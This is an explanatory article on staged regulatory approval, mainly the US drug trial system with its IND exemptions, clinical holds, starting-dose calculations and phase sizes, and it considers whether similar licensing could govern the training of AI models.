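# Staged approval when safety cannot be established before testing, and whether it can apply to AI training

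## Why must some things be tested before they can be shown to be safe?

Staged approval is a way of regulating products whose safety nobody can establish without first using them. A regulator grants a series of limited permissions, each one after the first based on evidence gathered under the previous one. Drug regulation is the best-known example, and regulators of nuclear reactors, aircraft and driverless cars take a similar approach. In the last few years, researchers, officials and some company heads have asked whether governments could permit the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models in the same way.

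### The circular problem

Suppose a company has invented a new sleeping pill. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, nobody may put a new drug into interstate commerce until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. The application must contain full reports of the investigations that show whether the drug is safe and whether it works.

Some of those investigations can use animals. In *Assuring the Safety of New Drugs* (1956), Ralph Smith, who then ran the FDA branch that reviewed new drugs, explained that animal studies show what kind of action a drug has, what an overdose does, and how wide the margin is between a useful dose and a toxic one. But the FDA has to decide whether the pill is safe for people who take it as its label directs, and Smith also noted that people vary widely in what they tolerate. The pill therefore has to be tested in people eventually. To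 get it to the doctors who would run those trials, the company will usually have to ship it across state lines, which the law forbids until the FDA has seen the trial results.

US law allows an exemption. The company files an investigational new drug application (IND), and the FDA lets it ship the unapproved pill for study only.

### How US law got there

Congress did not begin with this puzzle. It began with a company that had tested nothing.

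The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 covered adulterated and misbranded medicines only after they had reached the market. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections that patients had for some time taken safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes what followed. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, and the company sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) puts the number of deaths at 105, and FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law History* puts it at 107. Inspectors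 and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, and those six gallons caused all the deaths. The FDA had legal grounds to seize the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir" rather than a "solution", which implied that it contained alcohol when it contained none.

The sulfanilamide deaths are not strictly an example of the circular problem. A few simple animal experiments would have shown that the solvent was toxic, and so would reading the medical journals, which had already reported that it damaged kidneys. A rule requiring evidence before sale is an adequate response to that kind of carelessness, and Congress passed one the next year.

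Section 505 of the 1938 Act, in the copy held by the Farm-to-Consumer Legal Defense Fund (2018), required a company to submit full reports of its safety investigations before selling a new drug. The government had to refuse the application if the tests showed that the drug was unsafe or failed to show that it was safe. The weakness was that an application took effect automatically on the sixtieth day unless an official postponed or refused it, so a drug could go on sale because a reviewer missed the deadline.

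This rule also created the circle, because a company that needed evidence of safety before it could ship a drug also needed a lawful way to ship the drug to get that evidence. Congress provided one in a single sentence at the end of section 505, which directed the government to write regulations exempting drugs "intended solely for investigational use" by qualified experts. The sentence did not require reports or prior animal tests, and it did not limit the number of patients.

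Thalidomide, a sedative that the American drug company Merrell hoped to sell as Kevadon, went through that gap. By the time the application reached the FDA, Canada and 20 European and African countries had approved the drug, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. The file went to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) describes her as one of seven full-time and four part-time staff who reviewed every new drug application in the country. When the sixty days ran out, she asked Merrell for better evidence. Merrell had not proved thalidomide safe, and under the 1938 Act that was reason enough to hold it back, whether or not she thought at that point that it was dangerous.

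The drug turned out to deform fetuses, and *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* attributes more than ten thousand birth defects worldwide to it. Kelsey's objections kept it off the American market despite considerable commercial pressure, but there was almost no check on testing it. By 1962, about 20,000 American patients had taken it in what the same account calls an unregulated clinical trial. The FDA ties 17 births of deformed infants in the United States to thalidomide.

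The U.S. Congress closed the gap in October 1962 with the *Drug Amendments of 1962*. A drug could no longer go on sale just because the government had not objected. The government had to approve the application first, and it had 180 days to decide. Companies now had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. The important change for the circular problem, though, was to the exemption for research. Regulators could now make it conditional on preclinical tests, on signed promises from investigators to supervise their patients and not pass the drug on to anyone else, and on records and reports from which officials could later judge the drug. Investigators also had to tell patients that the drug was experimental and obtain their consent, with a large exception for cases where they thought this "not feasible" or against the patient's interests.

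### Several smaller decisions in place of one

A safety determination is a formal finding by a regulator or other responsible body that a product is safe enough for a stated use. Staged approval replaces a single determination with several smaller ones. It has five parts, though industries may name them differently.

In the sleeping pill example, the company must first meet an *entry standard*, which is what it must show before the first test may begin. This is less than it must show before it can sell the pill. Under the 1962 law, the preclinical tests must be "adequate to justify the proposed clinical testing". The test then runs under an *exposure limit*, a cap on how many people it can involve, how much of the drug it can use or, outside medicine, how much of the world it can affect. For the pill, the limit might be a couple of dozen volunteers taking a low dose for a few nights.

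While the test runs, there is *monitoring with power to stop*. The FDA does this mainly through the clinical hold, an order that delays or suspends a trial. According to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures Clinical Hold*, when a running study is put on hold, no new subjects may receive the drug, and those already taking it are expected to stop unless the FDA decides that continuing is safer for them. Under the federal regulations published in the eCFR, the FDA can also terminate the investigational new drug application (IND). The company must then end all its trials under that IND and recall or otherwise deal with the unused supplies. In 1937, by contrast, the government could seize the poisonous Elixir Sulfanilamide only because it was mislabeled, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none.

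A *progression rule* sets which result allows the next, usually larger, stage and which result ends the programme. The *final determination*, made after enough stages, is the finding that the pill is safe enough to sell for the use on its label. The 1938 Act had a final determination, but its text contained almost nothing of the other four parts. This largely explains how 20,000 people came to take thalidomide in a country that had never approved it.

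The entry standard and the final standard differ in what they apply to, not just in how strict they are. A final determination covers the pill's use by everyone who will take it as directed. An entry decision covers a single test of the pill, at a specified dose, in a particular group of volunteers, with a doctor monitoring them.

The two decisions also treat missing evidence of safety differently. At the final determination, the FDA must refuse a drug whose tests do not show it to be safe, even if nobody has shown that it does harm. At entry, the FDA does not block a test just because nobody yet knows whether the drug is safe, but it may halt a first trial if subjects would face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury". Therefore, when a new drug is first given to volunteers, nobody has shown it to be safe, and the FDA has concluded only that nothing shows it to be unreasonably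 dangerous to test.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), FDA can place a trial on hold if the application has too little information to assess the risks to subjects, and for this reason alone. FDA's *Clinical Hold Decision* likewise describes the hold as the tool for cases where the agency "does not believe, or cannot confirm" that a study avoids unreasonable risk. A company can therefore begin testing a drug without knowing whether it is safe, but it must know enough about the planned trial for someone else to judge how badly it could go.

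Both "unreasonable" and "safe" allow risks to be weighed against benefits. Smith wrote that "safety is a relative term," and his branch allowed drugs it knew to be dangerous when they could save or prolong life and no safer remedy existed. It would not have accepted the same danger in a sleeping pill.

### When the method works

Dividing a decision into stages makes it safer only if the early tests are small enough that a failure would be survivable, and if their results provide evidence about the later stages.

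Drug trials do fairly well on survival. At worst, volunteers die or are injured, which is terrible, but a sleeping pill does not spread to people who did not take it. An early trial can therefore hurt only about as many people as the investigators chose to expose.

The need for information is harder to satisfy than the need to keep a test small, and the two conflict. The harm from sulfanilamide seems relatively easy to detect, because the victims were ill for only one to three weeks and showed the same unmistakable signs of kidney failure. Closely observing a few patients would probably have been enough to stop the drug. But a trial with one patient could have cleared it. Ballentine's account includes a Georgia drugstore where one customer took six ounces of the elixir and came to no harm, while two others who bought it there died.

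Thalidomide poses a worse problem, because even a bigger trial might not have revealed the harm to fetuses. A study of how well adults sleep provides no information about that harm unless the investigators enrol pregnant women and follow the births, whether it has 20 patients or 20,000. An early stage can therefore be large and careful but almost worthless as a guide to the next one if the harm falls on people the investigators are not monitoring.

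The last stage of testing before approval also leaves some questions about safety unanswered. Smith thought ordinary use after a drug went on sale was usually a more severe test than the earlier supervised studies, because it could reveal unexpected effects or higher rates of known side effects. Under the 1938 Act, a drug remained legally "new", and subject to the restrictions on new drugs, until people had used it to a material extent or for a material time. The government could suspend permission to sell a drug if its hazards proved serious, and by 1956 it had done so for some drugs.

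### Why the question comes up for AI

Developers make a large AI model in several steps. In *pretraining*, a computer processes a very large amount of text and other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, typically billions of them, so that the model better predicts what comes next. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks such as writing a program or solving a mathematics problem, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. These two steps make up the training run. *Evaluation* means testing what the model can do and how it behaves, either at the end of training or on checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through. Next comes *internal deployment*, when the company's own staff use the model, and then, usually, *release* to customers or the public. In practice these steps can overlap, and a company may use one checkpoint internally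 while it trains the next.

AI training raises the circular problem because nobody can measure a model's abilities before the model exists. A regulator who wanted proof that a proposed model would be safe to train could get direct evidence only from the trained model, and until then would have only forecasts. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a way to approve frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability of their time), borrowing mainly from how the United States certifies aircraft designs. A regulator would authorise each large training run in advance, partly on the developer's estimates of how the model's capabilities will progress. But the proposal also warns that some abilities, such as solving difficult mathematics problems, have appeared in unpredictable jumps, which is some reason to distrust those estimates. It does recommend estimating capabilities at checkpoints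 to find out how predictable a run is.

A model also differs from the pill because its developers try it out while they are making it. A chemist can make a gram of a new compound and leave it in a flask, and no patient takes any until a trial begins. But reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, and a model that can run code or reach the internet may do damage before anyone has considered releasing it.

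Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, supported the idea of a permit in 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI efforts above a certain scale of capabilities. It is less clear whether such a permit should be modeled on drug approval. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that FDA-style approval translates best to particular applications of AI, which can be checked for safety and effectiveness at a specific task. Applying it to the general-purpose models underneath them would raise "potentially intractable challenges", above all how to list the possible harms in advance. *Certified Safe* is more hopeful. It holds that the steps of AI development are standard enough to fit an approval scheme and that few models need review.

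The two reports disagree less than they seem to, since *Certified Safe* says that compiling a comprehensive list of requirements and finding reliable experiments to test each one are among the main unsolved difficulties. The FDA judges a drug for the use stated on its label. A general-purpose model has no such label, so a regulator would have to decide what the model must be safe for before deciding whether it is safe.

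## How does the law let an unproven drug be given to people?

Suppose the company with the new sleeping pill has finished its first animal studies and wants to give the pill to a few volunteers. It must first file an IND to get its exemption from the ban on shipping unapproved drugs.

### An exemption from the shipping ban

Part 312 of the federal drug regulations, eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, sets out the terms of the exemption. Once an IND is in effect, the pill can be shipped without approval, provided that the shipment is for a clinical investigation. FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application* describes the IND as the means by which a company "technically obtains this exemption". This is something of a legal fiction, because the law uses a rule about interstate shipment to address whether it is acceptable to give the pill to people. In practice the fiction does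 little harm, because the same regulations also forbid the company to begin the trial until the IND is in effect.

The regulations still list an older name for the filing that describes the procedure better, "Notice of Claimed Investigational Exemption for a New Drug". The company claims an exemption and notifies the government, which then has a limited time to object.

The exemption is narrow. The pill's packaging must warn that federal law limits the pill to investigational use. The company may not promote the pill as safe or effective, sell it commercially, or unduly prolong a trial once it has enough data to apply for approval. It needs the FDA's written permission to charge for the pill, and even then it can recover only its direct costs. Without these conditions, a company could call its early customers research subjects and put off applying for approval indefinitely.

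### What the company files

The application covers animal studies, manufacturing, and the plan for the trial and the people who will run it.

The company reports what its animal studies showed about how the pill acts, how the body absorbs it and gets rid of it, and what harm it does. Depending on the drug and the stage of testing, the report includes harm to reproduction and to the developing fetus, which is the kind of harm thalidomide caused. The company must also name the people who evaluated these results and concluded that the trial was "reasonably safe" to begin, and give their qualifications. The company therefore makes the first judgement about safety.

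The manufacturing section lists the pill's components, including the inactive ones, and describes how the manufacturer checks the pill's identity, strength and purity. In 1937 an inactive ingredient, the solvent, killed Massengill's customers. The company must also show that the pill will stay chemically stable throughout the trial.

The trial plan, or protocol, sets out who may join, roughly how many people will take part, the highest dose, how long each person will take the drug and how doctors will monitor them. The application also gives the investigators' qualifications and often includes an investigator's brochure, which summarises the drug's known effects and possible risks for the doctors who will administer it. If any country has withdrawn the drug for safety reasons, the company has to disclose that.

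How much of this the company must supply depends on the trial it proposes. If volunteers will take the pill for only a few nights, the company needs less evidence that the pill is stable, and it can leave questions about years of nightly use for later. The FDA does not expect final specifications until the end of testing. The protocol for a first trial can be little more than an outline, except on points critical to safety.

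### Permission by silence

The company then waits thirty days. If the FDA does not order a clinical hold in that time, the IND goes into effect and the trial can begin. The FDA can also clear the trial sooner, but it does not typically send an approval letter, according to UNC's *U.S. Investigational New Drug Application → IND Application Process*.

Until 1962, a new drug could go on sale if the FDA did not object by a deadline. Congress ended that rule for sales, but much the same rule still applies to trials. It is easier to defend for trials because, if the FDA misses the deadline, the drug goes to a few dozen volunteers under medical supervision rather than the whole country. Still, when the FDA does not respond, a volunteer cannot tell whether its reviewers found nothing wrong or ran out of time.

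Once the IND is in effect, the company does not have to wait another thirty days to run another study or raise the dose in the current one. It must still send the FDA the new protocol and get an ethics board's approval first.

After a hold, the FDA's silence no longer allows a trial to proceed. The company must answer every deficiency in the FDA's letter, and the FDA then has thirty days to review the answer. Under the FDA's procedures, even if those thirty days pass without a response, the company may not proceed until the agency notifies it that the hold is over.

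Even if the FDA does not object, an institutional review board (IRB), a committee responsible for protecting research participants, must approve the study and keep reviewing it while it runs. Investigators must also obtain informed consent from the volunteers. A board can reject a trial that the FDA has no objection to, the FDA can halt a trial that a board has approved, and a volunteer can refuse to join a trial that both have allowed.

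### Grounds for a clinical hold

The FDA can place a Phase 1 trial, the stage at which people first take a drug, on hold if it finds that:

- subjects face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury";
- the investigators do not have the training and experience to run the trial;
- the investigator's brochure is misleading, erroneous or materially incomplete;
- the application contains too little information to assess the risks to subjects; or
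- the drug is for a life-threatening disease, and the trial excludes men or women who have the disease because the drug might harm their fertility or their future children. (There are exceptions, for instance when another trial of the drug admits them.)

The first ground requires a risk to be both unreasonable and significant, and the regulations set no numerical threshold for either. As with approval, whether a risk is unreasonable depends on the benefit, and healthy volunteers get no medical benefit from an untested sleeping pill.

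The fourth ground matters a great deal because a trial can go ahead unless the FDA objects. Without this ground, a company would do best to find out as little as possible. Suppose the company gave the pill to rats for a week and now wants volunteers to take it for three months. Nobody has any evidence that three months would hurt them, but the FDA can still stop the trial. The agency's listed reasons for a hold include animal data that do not support the proposed dose or duration, and impurities the company has not defined well enough for anyone to assess the hazard.

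In Phases 2 and 3, when larger groups take the drug, the FDA can also put a trial on hold if its plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". It cannot use this ground in Phase 1, a limit that companies and others argued about when the agency wrote the current rules in 1987. One commenter said that nobody could judge a study's safety without looking critically at its science. Others said that the FDA had no business stopping any study because it thought the science was poor. The FDA took a middle position in its published reply. It would leave the design of Phase 1 studies to companies, so as not to impede innovation, and accepted that a few poorly designed studies might go ahead as a result. The FDA said that a later-phase study that could not achieve its purpose would expose people to risk for "no scientific or regulatory value", so it would step in at those phases,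 but only for serious defects.

That last argument seems to apply to Phase 1 as well. If it is wrong to expose three hundred patients to a drug in a study that cannot teach anybody anything, it seems wrong to expose thirty. The Phase 1 rules do allow such a study, but only if it is reasonably safe, because the FDA can treat a dangerous design as a safety problem. One of the FDA's examples of grounds for a hold is a trial that gives every subject the dose at the same time when the drug has a high potential for unpredictable acute reactions.

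A hold can cover every trial under an IND or just one of them. Unless subjects are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA first tries to settle the problem with the company. It can then order the hold by telephone and send its written reasons up to thirty days later. In 1987 some commenters wanted 48 hours' notice of a hold, or a right to exhaust their appeals before certain holds took effect. The FDA refused, saying its reviewers had so little time to decide whether a study should begin or continue. In a sense, companies accept quick, informal holds in exchange for quick permission by default.

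### How often the FDA objects

FDA staff examined all 1,410 first-time INDs that the agency's drug centre received in fiscal year 2013. The FDA placed 125 of them, or 8.9 percent, on hold within the first thirty days. Of those holds, 67 involved problems with the clinical plan, 60 with product quality and 39 with animal toxicology. Some applications had more than one kind of problem.

Most of the clinical objections were about missing safeguards, such as criteria for when to stop giving the drug to a patient who reacted badly. In 62 of the 67 cases, nobody had seen the drug harm people. In the other five, the company had failed to deal with a safety problem that doctors had already seen with the drug or related drugs. Of the 60 applications with quality problems, 22 lacked proper certificates showing what was in the product, and seven left out all or major parts of the manufacturing section.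 About a third of the toxicology holds did involve worrying effects in animals, but overall the FDA objected more often because companies had not shown enough than because their drug looked dangerous.

These problems were often fixable. Of the 125 applications, 64 came off hold within a year, after a median of 111 days. Counting those, more than 95 percent of all the year's applications were active within a year.

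The FDA staff took the low rate of objection to mean that most applications are good. That may be right, but lenient reviewers would also rarely object. The study did not examine how often volunteers were seriously harmed in the trials the FDA allowed, which one would need to know to tell these explanations apart. It also left out holds on trials already running.

Some evidence suggests that the threat of a hold changes what companies do before they file. Karim Mikhail, who runs the FDA's centre for biological products, wrote in FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that companies fear holds and routinely submit more data than the agency needs. He blamed guidance that was not written specifically for Phase 1. If he is right, the 8.9 percent understates how much the possibility of a hold affects companies' behaviour, and some of the work they do to avoid one is wasted.

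The rate also varies with the product. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* reports that about a quarter of the 739 INDs for plant-based products that the FDA received through 2020 were initially put on hold or withdrawn because of safety concerns or insufficient information. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018) reported that the total number of holds had risen 36 percent since 2014, although this does not mean that the FDA was holding a larger share of applications.

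In September 2026, the FDA (2026) opened applications for a pilot that would do some of the review before the thirty days begin. Companies will pair with outside research institutions that advise them on their applications, and the FDA will review each part of an application when it is ready. The agency expects to choose eight to ten pairs. The pilot does not change the legal standard for letting a trial proceed or stopping it (National Law Review, *FDA Opens Applications for New Pilot to Shorten Drug Approval Times*).

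The FDA presents the pilot as a response to countries where trials start faster. Under Australia's notification scheme, for example, no regulator reviews the study data before the trial, according to Mondaq's *The Race For Clinical Trials* (2026), and companies can begin dosing within five to six weeks. But Harpreet Singh, a former division director at the FDA, said in BioSpace's *Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA’s Trialblazer rolls out* that the major delays occur at the sites that run the trials, so the thirty-day wait may not be what slows American trials down.

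### The route for medical devices

An unapproved medical device needs a similar exemption, the investigational device exemption (IDE), but the FDA examines riskier studies more closely.

A device study that poses a significant risk to its subjects needs a full application. College of St. Scholastica's *SOP #40 Research Studies Involving Investigational Medical Devices* requires the college's researchers to get FDA approval of the application before they proceed. Under eCFR's *FDA action on applications*, the FDA may approve a study, approve it with modifications or disapprove it. But the regulation also sets a thirty-day period, so West Virginia University's *SOP 023 Research Involving Investigational Devices and HUDs* lets researchers start thirty days after the FDA receives the application, unless they hear from the agency earlier. The rules for devices therefore differ less from those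 for drugs than the word "approval" suggests.

The bigger difference is that federal regulations (*21 CFR 812*) use a second legal fiction for lower-risk studies, treating them as already having an approved application unless the FDA has told the company otherwise. The company briefly explains to an IRB why the device does not pose a significant risk, and the board decides whether to approve the study. The company still has duties such as obtaining consent, monitoring the study and keeping records, but it does not have to apply to the FDA. This saves the agency a lot of routine work. It also means that the company makes the first judgement about whether its study needs FDA review, and the IRB, a local committee, is the main check on that judgement.

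The FDA also allows early feasibility studies, in which doctors try a device on a few patients before its maker has settled the design. These studies can help improve the device as well as evaluate it. An engineer can reshape a heart valve after seeing how it behaves in the first patients, whereas changing a drug's molecule makes it a different drug.

### What justifies the lower standard

A first trial can begin on less evidence than a sale requires, partly because so few people take part. A Phase 1 programme generally involves 20 to 80 people, but that range is not a legal maximum. The actual limit is the number the company proposes in its protocol, which the FDA can object to.

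The statute also reserves unapproved drugs for "experts qualified by scientific training and experience". A doctor who is watching a volunteer closely can stop the drug at the first sign of trouble. The FDA can disqualify investigators who repeatedly or deliberately break the rules. Until the FDA removed the option in 1987, these investigators could avoid disqualification by giving adequate assurances that they would comply in future.

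The company must also report harm, so that what happens to one volunteer can help protect the next. It must tell the FDA about an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction within seven days of first hearing of it. For other serious and unexpected reactions, it has fifteen days to notify the FDA and every investigator who is using the drug. But the fifteen days start only when the company determines that the event qualifies, which requires some evidence that the drug caused it, so a company that is slow to suspect its own drug will also be slow to report.

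Consent alone does not justify giving volunteers an experimental drug. The FDA can stop a trial when it finds the risk unreasonable, even if every volunteer knows the drug is experimental and has agreed to take it. Consent also depends on the other safeguards, because people can weigh only the dangers that someone has described to them. Some of the hold letters from 2013 objected to consent forms that described the risks inadequately. In a first trial nobody can describe all of the dangers, so volunteers agree to a dose with partly unknown effects, in the belief that competent people have looked for reasons not to give it.

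An exception for some emergency research suggests how much the system still relies on consent. In these trials, doctors have to treat patients who cannot consent, for example because they are unconscious. A company that wants to run such a trial must file a separate IND and may not begin without written authorization from the FDA. The agency still has only thirty days to decide, so the extra protection comes from requiring an official to make a decision and put it in writing. A natural reading is that letting other trials begin without an explicit FDA decision is tolerable partly because each volunteer also decides whether to take part, so someone else has to decide when patients cannot.

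### Risks to people who did not agree

The drug rules give much less protection to people outside the trial. They define a "subject" as someone who takes part in the trial, and the Phase 1 grounds for a hold are almost entirely about subjects.

The exception is the ground concerning future children. The FDA can hold a trial if the company excludes patients with a life-threatening disease because the drug might harm children they have later. (The company may still exclude women who are already pregnant.) Only the patient can consent to this risk, because the child does not exist yet. The policy may well be right, since the patient could die without treatment. But the patient's consent cannot justify the risk to the child, so the justification has to be a regulator's judgement that the patient's need matters more.

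Other protections for outsiders are limited. An IND must include an environmental assessment or a claim that the drug is exempt from one, but none of the grounds for putting a Phase 1 trial on hold mentions the environment or bystanders. The statute does let the FDA impose conditions "relating to the protection of the public health". The agency can also put some less rigorously designed studies on hold if they are not in the public interest, though it ordinarily intends to use this power only to stop further enrolment. In 1987, however, it changed the test for ending an IND immediately from a danger to "the public health" to a danger to "the health of individuals", because it wanted the procedure to focus more directly on individuals. The new wording could include a bystander, but it does not suggest that officials had bystanders in mind.

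The justifications for giving volunteers an unproven drug are weaker when the product could also affect people outside the trial. A sleeping pill carries little of this risk, but volunteers given a weakened live virus could pass it on to their families. The volunteers' consent does not cover their families, and although investigators could perhaps ask the families too, they could not ask everyone the families might meet. Limiting enrolment no longer limits how many people the test can affect, investigators do not examine anyone outside the trial, and the duty to report harm helps only if somebody connects a stranger's illness with the virus. An AI model that could act outside its developer's computers during training would raise the same difficulty.

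A trial like this might still be justified, since governments already let people impose small risks on strangers, for instance by licensing them to drive. But a public body would first have to weigh the danger to outsiders against the benefits and find it acceptable, and the FDA's failure to object within thirty days is poor evidence that this has happened. The rule for emergency research is a better model because it requires the FDA to authorize the trial in writing before it starts.

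## How does each phase of a drug trial justify the next?

Before anyone takes the sleeping pill, the investigators have to choose a dose for the first volunteer. They then decide when it is safe to give more, and when they know enough to move from a few dozen people to a few hundred.

### The first dose

The FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005) sets out the standard way to calculate that dose for healthy adults. The FDA still lists it as final guidance, which is not legally binding. The calculation starts from the "no observed adverse effect level" (NOAEL), the highest dose at which treated animals do not suffer significantly more adverse effects than untreated ones. A biologically important harm counts even if the study had too few animals to make it statistically significant.

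Suppose the NOAEL for the sleeping pill is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg) in rats. Small animals usually tolerate more of a drug for their weight than large ones do, so the company cannot give people the same dose per kilogram. The FDA assumes that toxic doses are about the same across species per square metre of body surface. To convert the rat dose on this basis, the company divides it by 6.2, which gives a "human equivalent dose" of about 8 mg/kg. It then divides by a safety factor, normally 10, and gets about 0.8 mg/kg. For a 60-kilogram volunteer, the first dose could be at most about 48 milligrams.

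If the company has tested several species, it normally uses the one that gives the lowest human equivalent dose, which is not always the species that tolerated the lowest dose. If dogs could take only 20 mg/kg of the pill without harm, they would tolerate less than the rats. But dividing by 1.8, the divisor for dogs, gives a human equivalent dose of 11 mg/kg, which is still higher than the dose calculated from the rats, so the rats would set the limit.

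The surface-area rule comes mainly from studies of cancer drugs in the 1960s and 1970s. Later analyses of the same drugs found that a slightly different formula fitted better, but the FDA kept the old one, partly because it gives lower starting doses. The safety factor of 10 has less evidence behind it, and the FDA calls it "a historically accepted value". The factor has to allow for people being more sensitive than animals, and for harms that are hard to detect in a rat, such as headaches. The agency advises a larger factor, chosen mostly by judgement, if the harm in animals was irreversible, came without warning signs or rose steeply with the dose, or if the drug acts on a target that nobody has tried in people before.

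A more cautious method starts from the *minimal anticipated biological effect level* (MABEL), the lowest dose investigators expect to have any biological effect in a person. They estimate it from animal data and from tests on human cells, for example of how strongly the drug binds to its target and how much of the target a given dose would occupy. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) recommends that healthy volunteers normally start below the dose expected to be pharmacologically active. The company can base the starting dose on the MABEL, the active dose or the NOAEL, depending on how uncertain the animal evidence is.

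If the sleeping pill begins to affect human brain receptors at about 0.05 mg/kg, a first dose set at the MABEL would be one-sixteenth of the 0.8 mg/kg based on the rat data. The trial would take longer, because the investigators would have to double the dose four times, with a new group of volunteers at each step, to reach the other method's starting dose. That delay seems reasonable for a sleeping pill, but less so in a trial for patients with a severe disease, who would be taking doses too small to help them. The European agency accepts that a very low starting dose may be wrong for some of those trials.

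### Raising the dose

The first dose could be wrong no matter how the company calculates it, so it helps to start with only one person. The European Medicines Agency expects one volunteer in each new group to receive the drug before the others, an arrangement called sentinel dosing. If the trial uses a placebo, a second volunteer can take that at the same time. The investigators then wait and review the results before anyone else in the group takes the drug. The length of the wait depends on how long the drug stays in the body and keeps acting. The investigators repeat this process at each higher dose.

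After the first group, the investigators need a rule for deciding whether to raise the dose. Cancer trials have long used one called "3+3". Three patients take a dose, and the investigators count how many have a dose-limiting toxicity, meaning a harm the protocol defines as severe enough to count against a higher dose. If none does, the next patients get the next dose up. If one does, three more patients take the same dose, and the investigators raise it only if none of those three has a dose-limiting toxicity. If two or more patients at one dose have one, the escalation stops.

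Suppose the true chance that a patient has such a toxicity at this dose is p. The chance that all of the first three escape is (1 − p)³. The chance that exactly one of them is harmed is 3p(1 − p)², and the next three must then all escape, which has a further chance of (1 − p)³. The total chance of moving up is therefore:

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵

This comes to about 91 percent if the dose harms one patient in ten, 49 percent if it harms three in ten, and 17 percent if it harms half of them. So the rule often gets a single step wrong.

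The rule does better over several steps, because if one dose is too high, the next is normally more harmful and so more likely to fail. If one dose harms half the patients and the next harms 70 percent, the chance that both pass is only about 0.6 percent. But the rule protects only against common harms. A dose that gravely injures one patient in fifty will pass more than 99 percent of the time. The rule also counts only the harms that have appeared by the time the investigators decide.

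It would be hard to defend using 3+3 for the sleeping pill. Cancer drugs are often unavoidably toxic, and the patients may have a good reason to take the highest dose they can bear. A healthy volunteer does not, and the European Medicines Agency considers it inappropriate to look for the maximum tolerated dose in healthy people. Its guideline recommends that dosing stop if even one healthy volunteer has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two in the same group have severe reactions that fall short of "serious". (A severe headache, for example, is not usually a serious reaction in the regulatory sense, which covers things like death, hospitalisation and lasting disability.)

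If six volunteers take the drug at each dose and one serious reaction is enough to stop, a dose that causes such reactions in three people out of ten will pass about 12 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent under 3+3. Even under this stricter rule, a dose that causes them in one person out of ten will pass about half the time.

### What each phase can and cannot show

Federal regulations in the eCFR divide the testing of a new drug before approval into three phases, which may overlap. Studies done after a drug goes on sale are often called Phase 4. The last column of the table shows the highest plausible rate of a particular harm when nobody in a group of typical size suffered it.

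| Phase | Usual size | Main purpose | Risk that could remain after no cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80 people | Find out how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear as the dose rises | 1 in 10, after 30 people |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Test whether the drug works for a particular condition, and find common short-term side effects | 1 in 100, after 300 people |
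| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | Weigh overall benefits and risks, and provide the basis for the label | 1 in 1,000, after 3,000 people |
| 4 | No fixed size | Look for rarer or slower harms in ordinary use | Depends on how many people investigators follow |

The figures in the last column come from the "rule of three". If a harm has probability p, the chance that n people all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat p as implausibly high once that chance falls below 5 percent, which happens when p is about 3/n. If none of 30 people are harmed, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 in 10. Nobody would knowingly sell a sleeping pill that put nearly one user in ten in hospital, but a Phase 1 trial with 30 people and no cases could not rule out that rate.

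A clean trial justifies one ten times larger because it cuts the plausible risk to each person by about the same factor, so the plausible number of injuries stays about the same. If the true rate of serious harm could still be 1 in 10 after a clean Phase 1, giving the pill to 300 people in Phase 2 could injure 30 of them. If all 300 are unharmed, the rate is probably below 1 in 100, and a Phase 3 trial of 3,000 could again injure about 30. In practice the number should be much lower, since the investigators would stop long before the thirtieth injury.

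Approval breaks this pattern. If none of the 3,000 people in a trial suffers a particular harm, its rate could still be 1 in 1,000, so 3,000 people could be harmed if three million then take the pill. This is consistent with Smith's view that ordinary use is usually a more severe test than the supervised studies. A harm that affects one user in 5,000 is more likely than not to be absent from a trial of 3,000.

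The possible benefit also has to grow. In Phase 1, the company should learn enough about how the pill behaves in the body to design a sound Phase 2 trial. Phase 3 comes only after early evidence suggests that the pill works, because safety alone would not justify testing a sleeping pill on 3,000 people.

The rule of three applies only to people like those in the trial, for as long as investigators followed them, and to harms that somebody looked for, so it would not have covered the risk of thalidomide in pregnancy. It also applies only when there are no cases at all. Suppose the pill raises the rate of heart attacks among older patients from 1 percent to 1.2 percent during a trial. Among 3,000 such patients, half of them on placebo, one would expect 15 heart attacks in the placebo group and 18 in the pill group, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

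### Who decides to stop

In most large trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who is taking the placebo. This keeps their hopes from biasing the results, but the people treating the patients may not notice that one group is doing worse. Many trials therefore have a data monitoring board, a committee of doctors and statisticians from outside the trial who can see each group's results while it runs. The board can recommend that the company continue the trial, change it or stop it. It may recommend stopping because the drug is doing harm, because the drug clearly works and the placebo patients should have it too, or because the trial is unlikely to show anything.

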